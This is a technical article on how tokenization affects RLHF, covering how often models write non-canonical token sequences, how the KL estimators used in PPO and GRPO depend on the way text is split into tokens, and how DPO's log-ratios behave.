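A string can have far too many segmentations to add up their probabilities one at a time. The abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* has more than 10²⁶⁷ under Llama 2's vocabulary. A language model conditions on the whole token sequence, so two segmentations of the same opening can lead to different probabilities for everything that follows, and a program computing the sum has to keep them separate. If each token's probability depended only on the token before it, the program could move through the string from left to right and merge all the segmentations that end with the same token at the same place. The sum would then be tractable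 despite the number of segmentations.

The paper proves that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The proof represents each true-or-false variable by a piece of text with alternative segmentations, and sets the model's probabilities so that the number of assignments satisfying the formula can be calculated from the sum. Even deciding whether any segmentation has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete.

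These worst-case results don't rule out good estimates for ordinary text. On strings from a science quiz, the paper's sampled estimates of the sum were practically equal to the canonical probability.

### Text that models write freely

Text that models generate without a prompt is much less canonical. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports that the share of canonical samples fell as length grew to 128 tokens, in tests of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture from the other two. Most of the non-canonical samples were not in English, and many contained code or languages that rely on Unicode characters beyond the basic alphabet. This helps explain why a model can be almost perfectly canonical on English quiz questions but not on unprompted text.

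Vieira and colleagues estimated the canonicality rate Z for six base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They generated text while blocking, at each step, every token that would make the sequence non-canonical, and recorded the total probability the model had given to the remaining tokens. They then multiplied these totals together within each sample and averaged the products over 2,000 samples to estimate Z.

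The log-losses they report imply these rates:

| Model | −log Z (bits) | Canonicality rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 27% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.9–2.0 | 26% |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 44% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.5 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.8–0.9 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.4 | 38% |

So most complete samples from five of these six models contain at least one non-canonical token. Even if only 0.1% of the probability goes to non-canonical tokens at each step, a sample of 1,000 tokens is canonical only 37% of the time. For the Llama models, the share of samples that are canonical levels off after 256 tokens. For GPT-2 it keeps falling, and Vieira and colleagues stopped its samples at 1,024 tokens, so the share for complete samples is probably much lower.

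Unusual formatting can also make the canonical tokenization unlikely. Vieira and colleagues give an example from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with extra spaces around the punctuation. The passage is a short English biography of an actor, and GPT-2 ranks its canonical tokenization fourth, with a probability of 2.7%.

### What the −log Z result implies for a penalty

The −log Z gain from conditioning a model on canonical output, mentioned earlier, has a short proof. Let p be the model, p⋆ the true distribution, which contains only canonical sequences, and g the model after conditioning. For a canonical sequence y, g(y) = p(y)/Z. Therefore

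KL(p⋆ || p) − KL(p⋆ || g) = E[log g(y) − log p(y)] = −log Z

where the average is over sequences from p⋆. The difference inside the brackets is the same for every canonical sequence, so the quality of the original model makes no difference to the gain.

On held-out text, the gain was 0.8 to 2.0 bits per string, as the table shows. The strings averaged between 160 and 370 bits, so the improvement was about 1% or less. Vieira and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, which blocks non-canonical tokens at each step without correcting for the distortion this causes. It gained at most 0.6 bits on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, but between 0.9 and 2.6 bits on WikiText. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 with and without the blocking, the version with blocking was better by at most 0.3 bits.

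If a policy writes only canonical tokens, replacing the reference model with its canonical version would lower the log-ratio of every response to a given prompt by −log Z. Because this shift is the same for every response to that prompt, it changes the reported KL but not which policy is best.

Switching to string probabilities would have a different effect, because the reference model's canonical share varies from string to string. With Gemma as the reference and a canonical policy, the token-level penalty is 0.75 nats higher than the string-level penalty for "tongueless" and almost the same for a common word. The token-level penalty would therefore slightly discourage the rare word, for a reason unrelated to how likely the reference model is to write it.

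### Answers to prompts

In RLHF, the policy usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and it answers prompts instead of writing freely. Such answers appear to be far more canonical than freely written text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that instruction-tuned models consistently wrote correctly tokenized answers even when their prompts were cut into random pieces or single characters.

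In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to…*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) found that both proprietary and open models often produce the same output string in several tokenizations, particularly when the output is not in English. They focus on price, because providers charge by the token and two users can therefore pay different amounts for the same answer.

Dong and Qin provide the most useful counts for reinforcement learning. They sampled 2,048 responses from each of four instruction-tuned models in each of three settings: three-digit addition, GSM8K (school math problems) with a chat template, and GSM8K without one. They then decoded and re-encoded every response. Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest rates of non-canonical responses, 4.1% and 5.2% in the two GSM8K settings. The rate was below 0.4% for every other combination of model and setting. Qwen3-8B produced one non-canonical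 response among its 6,144.

In 201 of the 274 stretches of text that differed, the model had written separate tokens that the encoder would have merged. Another 65 had a boundary in a different place, as when a model wrote `H|AVING` and the encoder produced `HAV|ING`.

Llama 3.1 8B's output is non-canonical 62% of the time when the base model writes without a prompt, but at most 0.34% of the time when the instruction-tuned version answers these mathematics problems. We can't attribute the whole difference to instruction tuning, because the answers were short (at most 200 tokens) and presumably mostly in English. Dong and Qin also used a sampler that drops the least likely tokens, up to 5% of the probability at each step. The KL penalty uses the full distribution, which may be less canonical than their counts suggest.

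Training can also raise the rate. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on prompts and answers with randomly split tokens. Without splitting, 0.01% of the tokens in its output were non-canonical. The rate was 1.7% when splitting increased the number of tokens in the training text by 9%, 5.9% when it increased the number by 24%, and 92% when it multiplied it by 2.5. A model fine-tuned this way could serve as a policy or a reference in preference training, although ordinary preference training doesn't split text like this.

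### Rates per token and rates per response

If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of being non-canonical, about 2.5% of 256-token responses contain at least one non-canonical token. If the chance is 1.7%, nearly 99% do.

The independence assumption is only approximate. Dong and Qin counted 274 differing stretches across 219 non-canonical responses, so most responses had only one. A typical stretch contained two tokens, because a word split in two counts as two differing tokens. In longer texts, non-canonical segmentations probably cluster more. Cao and Rimell found that a repeated word's average loss on news text was 2.59 if its segmentation stayed the same and 16.69 if it changed, which is far higher than the loss on a word's first appearance. A model that has segmented a name unusually once is therefore likely to do it the same way again.

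Confusing the per-token rate with the per-response rate can also make findings about model size seem to conflict. In informal experiments, one researcher found that 0% to 5% of tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context, and that the rate fell as models grew. Others measured the share of whole generations that were non-canonical and saw no such decline. Both findings can be right if larger models write longer responses. At a rate of 0.1% per token, 18% of 200-token responses are non-canonical, while at 0.05% per token, 26% of 600-token responses are.

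The published figures also leave it unclear whether canonicality increases with model size. The canonicality rates implied by Vieira and colleagues' results rise from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then fall at 8 billion. In Dong and Qin's audit, the smallest model was the least canonical, but it also belonged to an older generation than the other Qwen models.

### From rates to nats

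Suppose that, for every string, the reference model writes a non-canonical segmentation 5% of the time and the policy does so 0.5% of the time. If we sort the segmentations into canonical and non-canonical ones, the KL divergence between the two models is

0.995 · log(0.995/0.95) + 0.005 · log(0.005/0.05) ≈ 0.035 nats

With the rates reversed, it is

0.95 · log(0.95/0.995) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.005) ≈ 0.071 nats

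The segmentation term is at least this large. It is larger if the models also disagree about which non-canonical segmentation to use.

The same calculation gives a sense of scale for the measured rates, if we assume they hold for every string. The second column gives the policy's rate, where zero means the policy always uses canonical tokens.

| Reference model's non-canonical rate | Policy's rate | Segmentation term (nats) |
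|---|---|---|
| 0.34% (Llama 3.1 8B, addition) | 0 | 0.003 |
| 5.2% (Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K) | 0 | 0.053 |
| 62% (Llama 3.1 8B base, no prompt) | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.5% | 5% | at least 0.071 |
| 0.5% | 50% | at least 1.96 |

For a policy that answers prompts and becomes more canonical during training, the term is probably a few hundredths of a nat per response or less. It can be much larger for a policy that becomes less canonical than its reference. In an extreme example, the policy is Wolf and colleagues' model with a rate of 5.9% per token, and the reference is their version without splitting. If these rates applied independently at every token, the term would be about 0.3 nats per token, or 32 nats for a response of 100 tokens.

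The assumption that the rates hold for every string matters because overall rates can differ even when the segmentation term is zero. Suppose two models both write English canonically and write Basque non-canonically half the time, with the same segmentation probabilities for every string. If the reference model writes Basque in 10% of its responses and the policy in 1%, their overall non-canonical rates are 5% and 0.5%. The segmentation term is still zero, so all of the KL comes from the policy writing less Basque, which a reader can see in the text.

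Average rates give a valid lower bound if we take both averages over the strings that the policy writes. For the reference model, this means estimating what share of its probability for each of those strings falls on the canonical tokenization. Counting non-canonical samples from the reference model isn't enough to estimate this, and calculating it exactly requires the intractable sum over all tokenizations of the string.

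Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 6 nats on short continuations, and 0.035 and 0.071 nats are 0.6% and 1.2% of that. Longer responses offer more chances for non-canonical tokens, but they can also accumulate more KL from the text itself, so the percentages could rise or fall. A proper comparison needs the total KL and the segmentation probabilities from the same training run.

Nobody appears to have published how often the same model writes canonical tokens before and after reinforcement learning. Dong and Qin audited only starting checkpoints, and Wolf and colleagues changed the rate by fine-tuning on split text. Sampling responses to the same prompts from checkpoints before and after training would show whether the rate rises or falls. To measure the segmentation term, researchers would also have to estimate how the reference model divides its probability among the segmentations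 of the policy's responses.

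## KL estimates in PPO and GRPO

When the policy and the reference model both produce canonical tokens, the total KL doesn't depend on the tokenizer, but an estimate calculated from sampled tokens can still depend on it. The examples below isolate this effect by having both models split every string the same way, which makes the segmentation term zero.

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) both sample responses from the policy, then make those that score above a baseline more probable and the others less probable. PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. A response's advantage is its reward minus the baseline.

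In PPO, the KL penalty is part of the reward. The trainer subtracts β times a KL estimate at every token, and usually adds the reward model's score at the end of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The trainer treats the penalty as a constant when computing the gradient, so a response with a high log-ratio just gets a lower reward.

GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss instead, so the software differentiates the penalty formula itself with respect to the model's weights. The reported KL can be the same in both cases even though the updates differ.

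### Three estimators

Most training software uses one of three formulas from a blog post by Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Let ρ = π_ref/π be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

- k1 = −log ρ, the ordinary log-ratio
- k2 = ½ (log ρ)², half its square
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The average of k1 over samples from the policy is the KL, but single values can be negative, which makes the estimate noisy. k2 is never negative, but its average isn't the KL. k3 is also never negative, and its average is the KL because ρ − 1 averages to zero. This is because weighting each ρ by π gives the reference model's probabilities, which add up to one.

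Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2 was only 0.2% too high on average. With a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviation was 2 times the KL for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was 25% too high on average. k3 looked like the best choice, and it became the usual one in GRPO.

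### Splitting a word in two

Suppose the policy gives a word four times the probability that the reference model does. The word has ρ = 0.25 if it is a single token, but if it is split into two tokens, each might have ρ = 0.5.

| Estimator | One token | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| k2 | 0.961 | 0.480 |
| k3 | 0.636 | 0.386 |

Only k1 has the same value with one token as with two, because the log of the product of the two ratios is the sum of their logs. For k2, the one-token value exceeds the two-token value by log ρ₁ · log ρ₂, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the ratios of the pieces. For k3, the difference is (1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₂), which is 0.25 in this example.

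The difference for k3 averages to zero. Once the policy has written the first piece, 1 − ρ₂ averages to zero over the possible second pieces, so the product does too. The difference for k2 need not average to zero, because the average of −log ρ₂ is the KL at the second piece, which is positive unless the models agree there.

The earlier example with "cat", "axolotl" and "axon" shows both effects. The policy's probabilities were 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the reference model's were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. In the split version, "axolotl" and "axon" share the first token `ax`.

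| Word | k1, either way | k2, whole | k2, split | k3, whole | k3, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | −0.118 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| "axolotl" | 1.099 | 0.603 | 0.322 | 0.432 | 0.265 |
| "axon" | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.071 | 0.096 | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

Both models give "axon" the same probability, so all three estimators are zero when it is a single token. When it is split, the policy gives `ax` more probability than the reference model does, and the ending less. The two log-ratios sum to zero, so k1 is still zero for the word, but k2 and k3 are positive for both pieces. The sampled k3 penalty for "axon" is therefore 0 nats as a single token and 0.5 nats when split, although the average of k3 over all words is 0.071 nats either way. The average of k2 changes from 0.096 to 0.078.

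In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small model on addition, using k2 and a tokenizer that makes every character a token. If the drift on a four-digit number is spread evenly over its digits, k2 gives a quarter of the penalty it would give if the number were one token. If the drift is all on one digit, the penalty is the same as it would be for one token. The second case may be closer to their experiment, because they found that success depended on a few "critical tokens" where the policy had to depart from its earlier predictions.

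### Using the whole next-token distribution

The three formulas use only the probabilities of each sampled token. Amini and colleagues instead sum the exact next-token KL at every position in a sampled response. They call this estimator Rao-Blackwellized, after a statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known.

This estimator is never negative, and its average is the total KL. It takes little extra computation, since the model has to compute the next-token distributions anyway.

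To test it, Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it further to write positive ones. They sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts and compared estimates of the KL between the two models. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, averaged over prompts, in nats.

| Estimator | 1 sample per prompt | 5 samples | 10 samples |
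|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (k1) | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

k3 did far worse here than in Schulman's test. Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical problems, and its noise to rare samples that are much more probable under the reference model. They applied k3 to each response as a whole, whereas GRPO applies it to each token, and this makes a huge difference. Take a response with a log-ratio of −6. As a single unit it has ρ = 403, so k3 is 396. Spread the same log-ratio evenly over 24 tokens, and the k3 values add up to 0.8. The bad result in the table therefore doesn't carry over to k3 per token, but it does show how strongly k3 depends on the size of the units.

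The Rao-Blackwellized estimate also depends on how the text is split into tokens. In the example with three words, it is always 0.071 if each word is one token. If two of the words begin with the token `ax`, it is 0.044 when the policy writes "cat" and 0.175 when it writes `ax`. The average is still 0.071, but with larger tokens the estimator averages over more of the alternatives at once.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reproduces the experiment and finds a similar improvement, with the standard deviation falling from 3.32 for the log-ratio to 2.05 for the Rao-Blackwellized estimator. (These figures are larger, probably because they are for single prompts. Averaging over 512 prompts would divide them by about 23.) Fitting a coefficient to the correction lowers the standard deviation further, to 1.90.

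The same paper also gives a counterexample to Amini and colleagues' purported proof that their estimator is never noisier than the log-ratio. In the counterexample, responses have two tokens, and the Rao-Blackwellized estimate is 0.14 or 1.24 nats with equal probability. One way to get these values is to have the policy choose between two first tokens with equal probability, while the reference model gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. After the 1/4 token, the models agree. After the 3/4 token, the policy always writes one particular token, to which the reference model gives probability 1/3. Every response then has a log-ratio of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the plain estimate has no noise. The variation at the first token cancels the variation at the second, but the Rao-Blackwellized estimate loses this cancellation because it averages each position separately. If each response were a single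 token, the Rao-Blackwellized estimate would also be 0.69 every time.

In practice the estimator still seems useful. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with it and 18 with the log-ratio, using different values of β. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% came from Rao-Blackwellized training, as did 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. But they warn against simply putting the estimator into existing PPO code, because PPO reuses responses from a slightly older policy, and the exact sum over next tokens then has the wrong average.

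Some trainers save memory by storing only the most probable tokens and merging the rest into one. Zhang (2026) proves in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that this underestimates the KL at each position by exactly the divergence within the merged group. The size of the underestimate depends on the tokenizer, because a different vocabulary would put different tokens in the merged group.

### What the gradients do

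A KL estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong update. When software differentiates the estimate, it treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the gradient leaves out how changing the weights changes which responses the policy will generate. Tang and Munos found this mistake in a number of open-source projects and papers.

A k1 penalty in the loss adds noise to the gradient without pulling the policy back toward the reference. The reference model's probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the gradient of k1 is the gradient of log π, which averages to zero over samples from the policy. In the reward, k1 gives the correct gradient on average.

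*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tests how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four setups and several values of β.

| Setup | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No, averages to zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable |

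k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6.21% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama the figures were 15.94% and 3.65%. Adding the same estimator to both the reward and the loss also corrects the gradient, and in a further test with Qwen this again beat k3 in the loss. When the training data came from much older versions of the policy, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty.

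These experiments used automatic answer checks, and performance generally fell as β rose. They are better evidence about stability than about how well the penalty protects against errors in a learned reward model.

*A Comedy of Estimators* explains why k3 is stable in the loss by showing that its gradient reduces KL(π_ref || π), the divergence with the two models swapped, at each token. The sum of this swapped divergence over the contexts the policy visits depends on how the text is split. In the three-word example, the sum is 0.051 nats with whole words and 0.065 nats with `ax` as a separate token. The average k3 is 0.071 nats in both cases, so a trainer who checked only the reported KL would not notice that the update had changed.

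For the word with four times its reference probability, a k1 penalty in the reward pushes down the word's log-probability with a weight of 1.386, however the word is split. With k3 in the loss, the weight on each token is 1 − ρ, which is 0.75 if the word is one token and 0.5 if it is two. With k2 in the loss, the weight on each token is its log-ratio, which is 1.386 if the word is one token and 0.693 if it is two, so splitting the word evenly in two makes the penalty pull half as hard on it.

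k2 has attracted new interest because of its gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that k2 in the loss has the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy, and combines it with the value of k3. If the trainer applies k2 token by token, though, the gradient is correct only for the KL at each context, and it omits the effect of early tokens on which contexts come up later. Tang and Munos call this a partial gradient. How much it leaves out depends on the cutting, because a choice that is spread over two tokens has an early and a late part, while the same choice made in one token does not.

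Adding up the log-ratios before squaring avoids the problem. The gradient is then the log-ratio of the whole response times the gradient of its log-probability. This is correct on average and doesn't depend on how the response is split into tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses this version for diffusion language models, which don't generate text one token after another. In its comparison, using k1 in the loss drove the KL estimate far below zero and made the gradients unstable.

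Many trainers still use k3 in the loss, which leaves out part of the gradient. Some do this deliberately. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), for example, uses k3 per token and omits that part because it is so noisy.

### Sums and averages

A sum of log-ratios doesn't depend on how many tokens the text has, but an average per token does. Suppose a 600-byte response has a total log-ratio of 12 nats. The average is 0.08 nats per token if the tokenizer splits the response into 150 tokens, and 0.04 if it splits it into 300. The log-ratio per byte is 0.02 nats in both cases.

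This matters most when training weighs an average penalty against a reward for the whole response. With β = 0.1, the summed penalty is 1.2 under both tokenizers, while the averaged penalty is 0.008 under the first and 0.004 under the second. A run with the second tokenizer would need to double β to get the same effect. Likewise, two runs with a logged KL of 0.05 nats per token have not drifted equally far if one tokenizer uses twice as many tokens for the same text.

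Summing k2 or k3 over a response's tokens does not remove the dependence on tokenization. The sum of k2 changes with how the text is split into tokens, even on average, and the sum of k3 changes for individual responses.

### GRPO's division by length

In its usual form, GRPO also divides by the number of tokens, but it divides the reward term as well as the penalty. Take a response y with T tokens and advantage A, sampled from the current policy. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, and k_t for the KL estimate at token t. The response's contribution to the update is

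(1/T) · [ A · ∇ log π(y) − β · Σ_t ∇k_t ]

The gradients of the token log-probabilities add up to ∇ log π(y), so the reward term in the brackets is the same for every tokenizer. If the text takes twice as many tokens, the factor 1/T halves the reward term and the penalty together. The trade-off between reward and drift within the response therefore survives the division. (With k3, the sum of the penalty gradients can still change for the reasons given above.)

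This assumes the penalty is inside the average over tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* writes the GRPO objective with the KL outside it. Taken literally, that formula divides the reward term by T but not the penalty, so a tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens would make the penalty relatively stronger. Comparing two GRPO runs therefore requires checking which version the code implements.

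Even with the penalty inside, dividing by the number of tokens changes how much each response counts. Suppose two 600-byte responses to the same prompt have equally large advantages, but the English one has 150 tokens and the Basque one has 300. The gradient for the Basque text then gets half the weight. A tokenizer that handled Basque as efficiently as English would give them equal weight.

The division also favours long wrong answers, because a negative advantage has less effect on each token when the response has more tokens. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) credits a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this length bias. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the response's length, so splitting a response into more tokens no longer reduces each token's weight.

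### Averaging only the penalty

Some methods average the KL penalty over tokens but not the rest of the objective. GraphDPO, the method in *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), trains on several ranked responses per prompt. It scores each response by its summed log-ratio, as is usual in direct preference optimization, but divides the log-ratios in the KL penalty by the number of tokens.

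The response with 12 nats of drift gets the same score whether its text is split into 150 or 300 tokens, but the penalty falls from 0.08 at 150 tokens to 0.04 at 300. The tokenizer therefore changes the balance between the preference data and the penalty. Liu and colleagues reduce the penalty's coefficient to zero during training, so the tokenizer affects this balance mainly in the early steps.

There is a further problem if the software differentiates the formula as written. The formula is k1 in the loss, whose gradient would average to zero if it were a sum. Dividing by the length leaves something behind:

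E[ (1/T) · ∇ log π(y) ] = ∇ E[1/T]

The reference model doesn't appear in this expression, so the term does nothing to limit drift from it. Lowering the loss lowers the average of 1/T, which encourages responses with more tokens. A policy could produce more tokens by writing longer text or by splitting the same text into more pieces. This side effect of token counting is weak for long responses, because 1/T is then tiny.

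### Temperature and top-p

The averages above no longer hold if the sampler changes the policy's distribution before drawing tokens. Temperature raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales the results. Top-p sampling keeps the fewest most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p, and top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. All three work on one token at a time.

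Suppose a conversation has five equally likely speakers: Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles and Cathryn. If each name is one token, each has a probability of 20% at any temperature. If the first letter is a separate token, "A" has a probability of 20%, and "B" and "C" have 40% each. Alice's probability then falls to 17% at a temperature of 0.8, and to zero if the sampler keeps only the top two tokens.

The programmer who came up with this example also tested the effect by training two small models with GPT-2's architecture on the same web text. One model's tokenizer always made "c" a separate token at the start of a word. When they sampled from the unmodified probabilities, the two models produced about the same share of words starting with each letter. When they sampled with a temperature of 0.8 from only the top 200 tokens, the altered tokenizer raised the share of words starting with "c" from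 4% to 10%.

Someone else repeated the test on Shakespeare, still keeping the top 200 tokens. The share was 3.1% with the normal tokenizer. With the altered one, it was 5.3% at temperature 1, 6.6% at 0.8 and 7.3% at 0.1. Another reader objected that ordinary models have no reason to favour a token like "c", because they learn to write common words as single tokens. The experimenter agreed, and had forced the split to make the effect visible. The effect should still occur wherever a real tokenizer uses the same piece in many words, such as "un" or "non" at the start, but nobody in the discussion measured its size in a production model.

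According to one reply about reinforcement learning, this bias should not arise if a trainer samples at temperature 1 from the full distribution, because the ideal update then depends only on the probabilities and rewards of complete outputs. Tokenization would still affect which outputs the policy explores and how easily the network can change.

Temperature affects KL estimates more than it affects the text. Suppose we sample the same three words at temperature 0.7 and calculate k1 from the original probabilities. The true KL is 0.071 nats, but the average estimate is negative (−0.016 nats) if each word is one token and positive (0.007 nats) if two of them share the token `ax`. Low temperature oversamples "cat", which has a negative log-ratio, and the amount of oversampling depends on how the words are split into tokens.

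Top-p has the same problem. At p = 0.9, if each word is one token, the sampler drops "axon" because "cat" and "axolotl" together already reach 95%. If "axolotl" and "axon" share the first token `ax`, the sampler has to keep both first tokens to reach 90%, and then both endings after `ax` to reach 90% again, so "axon" keeps its 5%.

PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution whose probabilities it uses. With other tokens, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. Switching to k3 therefore doesn't fix the estimate when a trainer re-encodes sampled text into different tokens, because the same condition fails.

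Zhang instead records the probabilities that the sampler used, including temperature and other changes. An estimate based on those can have the correct average for the sampler's distribution, but that distribution still depends on the tokenizer, as Alice's share shows. Sampling at temperature 1 without dropping any tokens avoids both problems, and *A Comedy of Estimators* uses temperature 1 in its main experiments.

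### Clipping

PPO and GRPO often take several training steps on the same batch of responses. To keep the policy from moving too far on old data, they compare each token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. If the ratio leaves a set range in the direction the advantage pushes it, the token stops contributing to the reward part of the update. Amini and colleagues use a common range, 0.8 to 1.2.

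Suppose a well-rewarded word has become 40% more probable since the policy wrote it. If the word is one token, its ratio is 1.4, which is above the limit of 1.2, so the trainer stops pushing it up. If the word is two tokens whose probabilities have risen equally, each has a ratio of 1.18, so the trainer can keep pushing both up. With equal rises, a word can become 20% more probable before reaching the limit if it is one token, 44% if it is two, and 73% if it is three.

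Splitting a word into several tokens can also trigger clipping. If the first piece of a word has become 50% more probable and the second piece a third less probable, the probability of the whole word has not changed. As a single token, the word would have a ratio of 1 and get its full update, but when it is split, the first piece has a ratio of 1.5, which is over the clipping limit.

Some newer methods compare whole responses instead. GSPO, which Verma credits with preventing collapse in models that route tokens to different subnetworks, takes the T-th root of the probability ratio for the complete response, where T is the number of tokens. If a response has become 35% more probable, the result is 1.002 with 150 tokens and 1.001 with 300. GSPO's clipping limits are very close to 1, so the number of tokens can still determine whether a response is clipped.

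## DPO and SimPO: summed and averaged log-probabilities

PPO and GRPO sample new responses throughout training and estimate the KL from them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a policy without that sampling or a separate reward model. It uses a fixed set of response pairs in which people or another model have marked the better response. The loss contains no KL estimate, but it comes from the same KL-penalized objective and depends on the same log-ratios. DPO adds up the log-ratios of a response's tokens, while several later methods average per token.

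### The loss and its implicit reward

The best policy under the KL penalty is π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Rafailov and colleagues solve this formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log [π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

If a policy is optimal for some reward, its log-ratios therefore reveal that reward, up to a constant. The other ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices. It gives the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l as σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss for the policy itself, averaged over the pairs in the data:

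L = −log σ( β · log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β · log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] )

The term β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] is the implicit reward of response y. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response later has a log-ratio of 4 nats and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −6 nats, then with β = 0.1 the rewards differ by 1 and the loss is 0.31.

DPO's implicit reward is the sum of token log-ratios over the whole encoded response. As with k1, splitting the same text into more tokens leaves this sum unchanged if both models split text in the same way.

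The per-token terms do change, which matters for methods that reuse them. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) uses a DPO-trained model's log-ratio for each token as that token's reward in PPO. It reports a gain of 7.5 points over ordinary PPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With a different tokenizer, the rewards for a given text would have the same total but arrive at different points, as with the two pieces of "axon" in the earlier example.

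### A constraint without samples

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit, because it enters only through the reference model. The reference model may have generated the responses in the data before training, but the policy generates none during training. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two stored responses in each pair.

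Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, show what this leaves open with an example of three possible responses. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The data contain a single pair, in which B is better than A, and C never appears. Here are two policies that could result:

| | A (rejected) | B (preferred) | C (not in the data) | Log-ratio of B minus log-ratio of A | KL (nats) |
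|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Policy 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

Both policies make B twice as probable as A, so they have the same DPO loss. But policy 2 has more than four times the KL, and it mostly writes a response that nobody has judged.

In real training runs, the preferred and the rejected response often both lose probability, as in policy 2. Im and colleagues find that a few tokens account for much of this drop. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically around −10.

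To fix this, they add a penalty on changes in the combined probability of the two responses. Because the probability of a long response is tiny, they take the |y|-th root of each probability before adding them, where |y| is the number of tokens in that response. The penalty therefore depends on how many tokens each response has.

### Only canonical tokens

Preference datasets hold responses as text, and the trainer encodes that text before computing the loss. Every response in the data is therefore canonical, and DPO compares the probabilities of canonical token sequences, not of strings. Write c(s) for the canonical tokenization of a string s, and q(s) and q_ref(s) for the shares of the string's probability that the policy and the reference model put on it. Then

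log [π(c(s)) / π_ref(c(s))] = log [π(s) / π_ref(s)] + log [q(s) / q_ref(s)]

The implicit reward of a preferred response can rise because the policy writes the text more often, or because it uses the canonical tokenization more often when it does. The implicit reward of a rejected response can fall because the policy has shifted toward other tokenizations of the same text.

Suppose that C in the table is the same text as A, but in non-canonical tokens. Policy 2 then produces the rejected text 80% of the time, up from 70%, although its DPO loss has improved. In PPO, the policy would sample C during training and the reward model would give it the same low score as A, but DPO does not sample or score C. If the reward depends only on the string, the best policy under an explicit KL penalty splits text into tokens exactly as the reference model does, but many policies that split it differently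 reach the same DPO loss.

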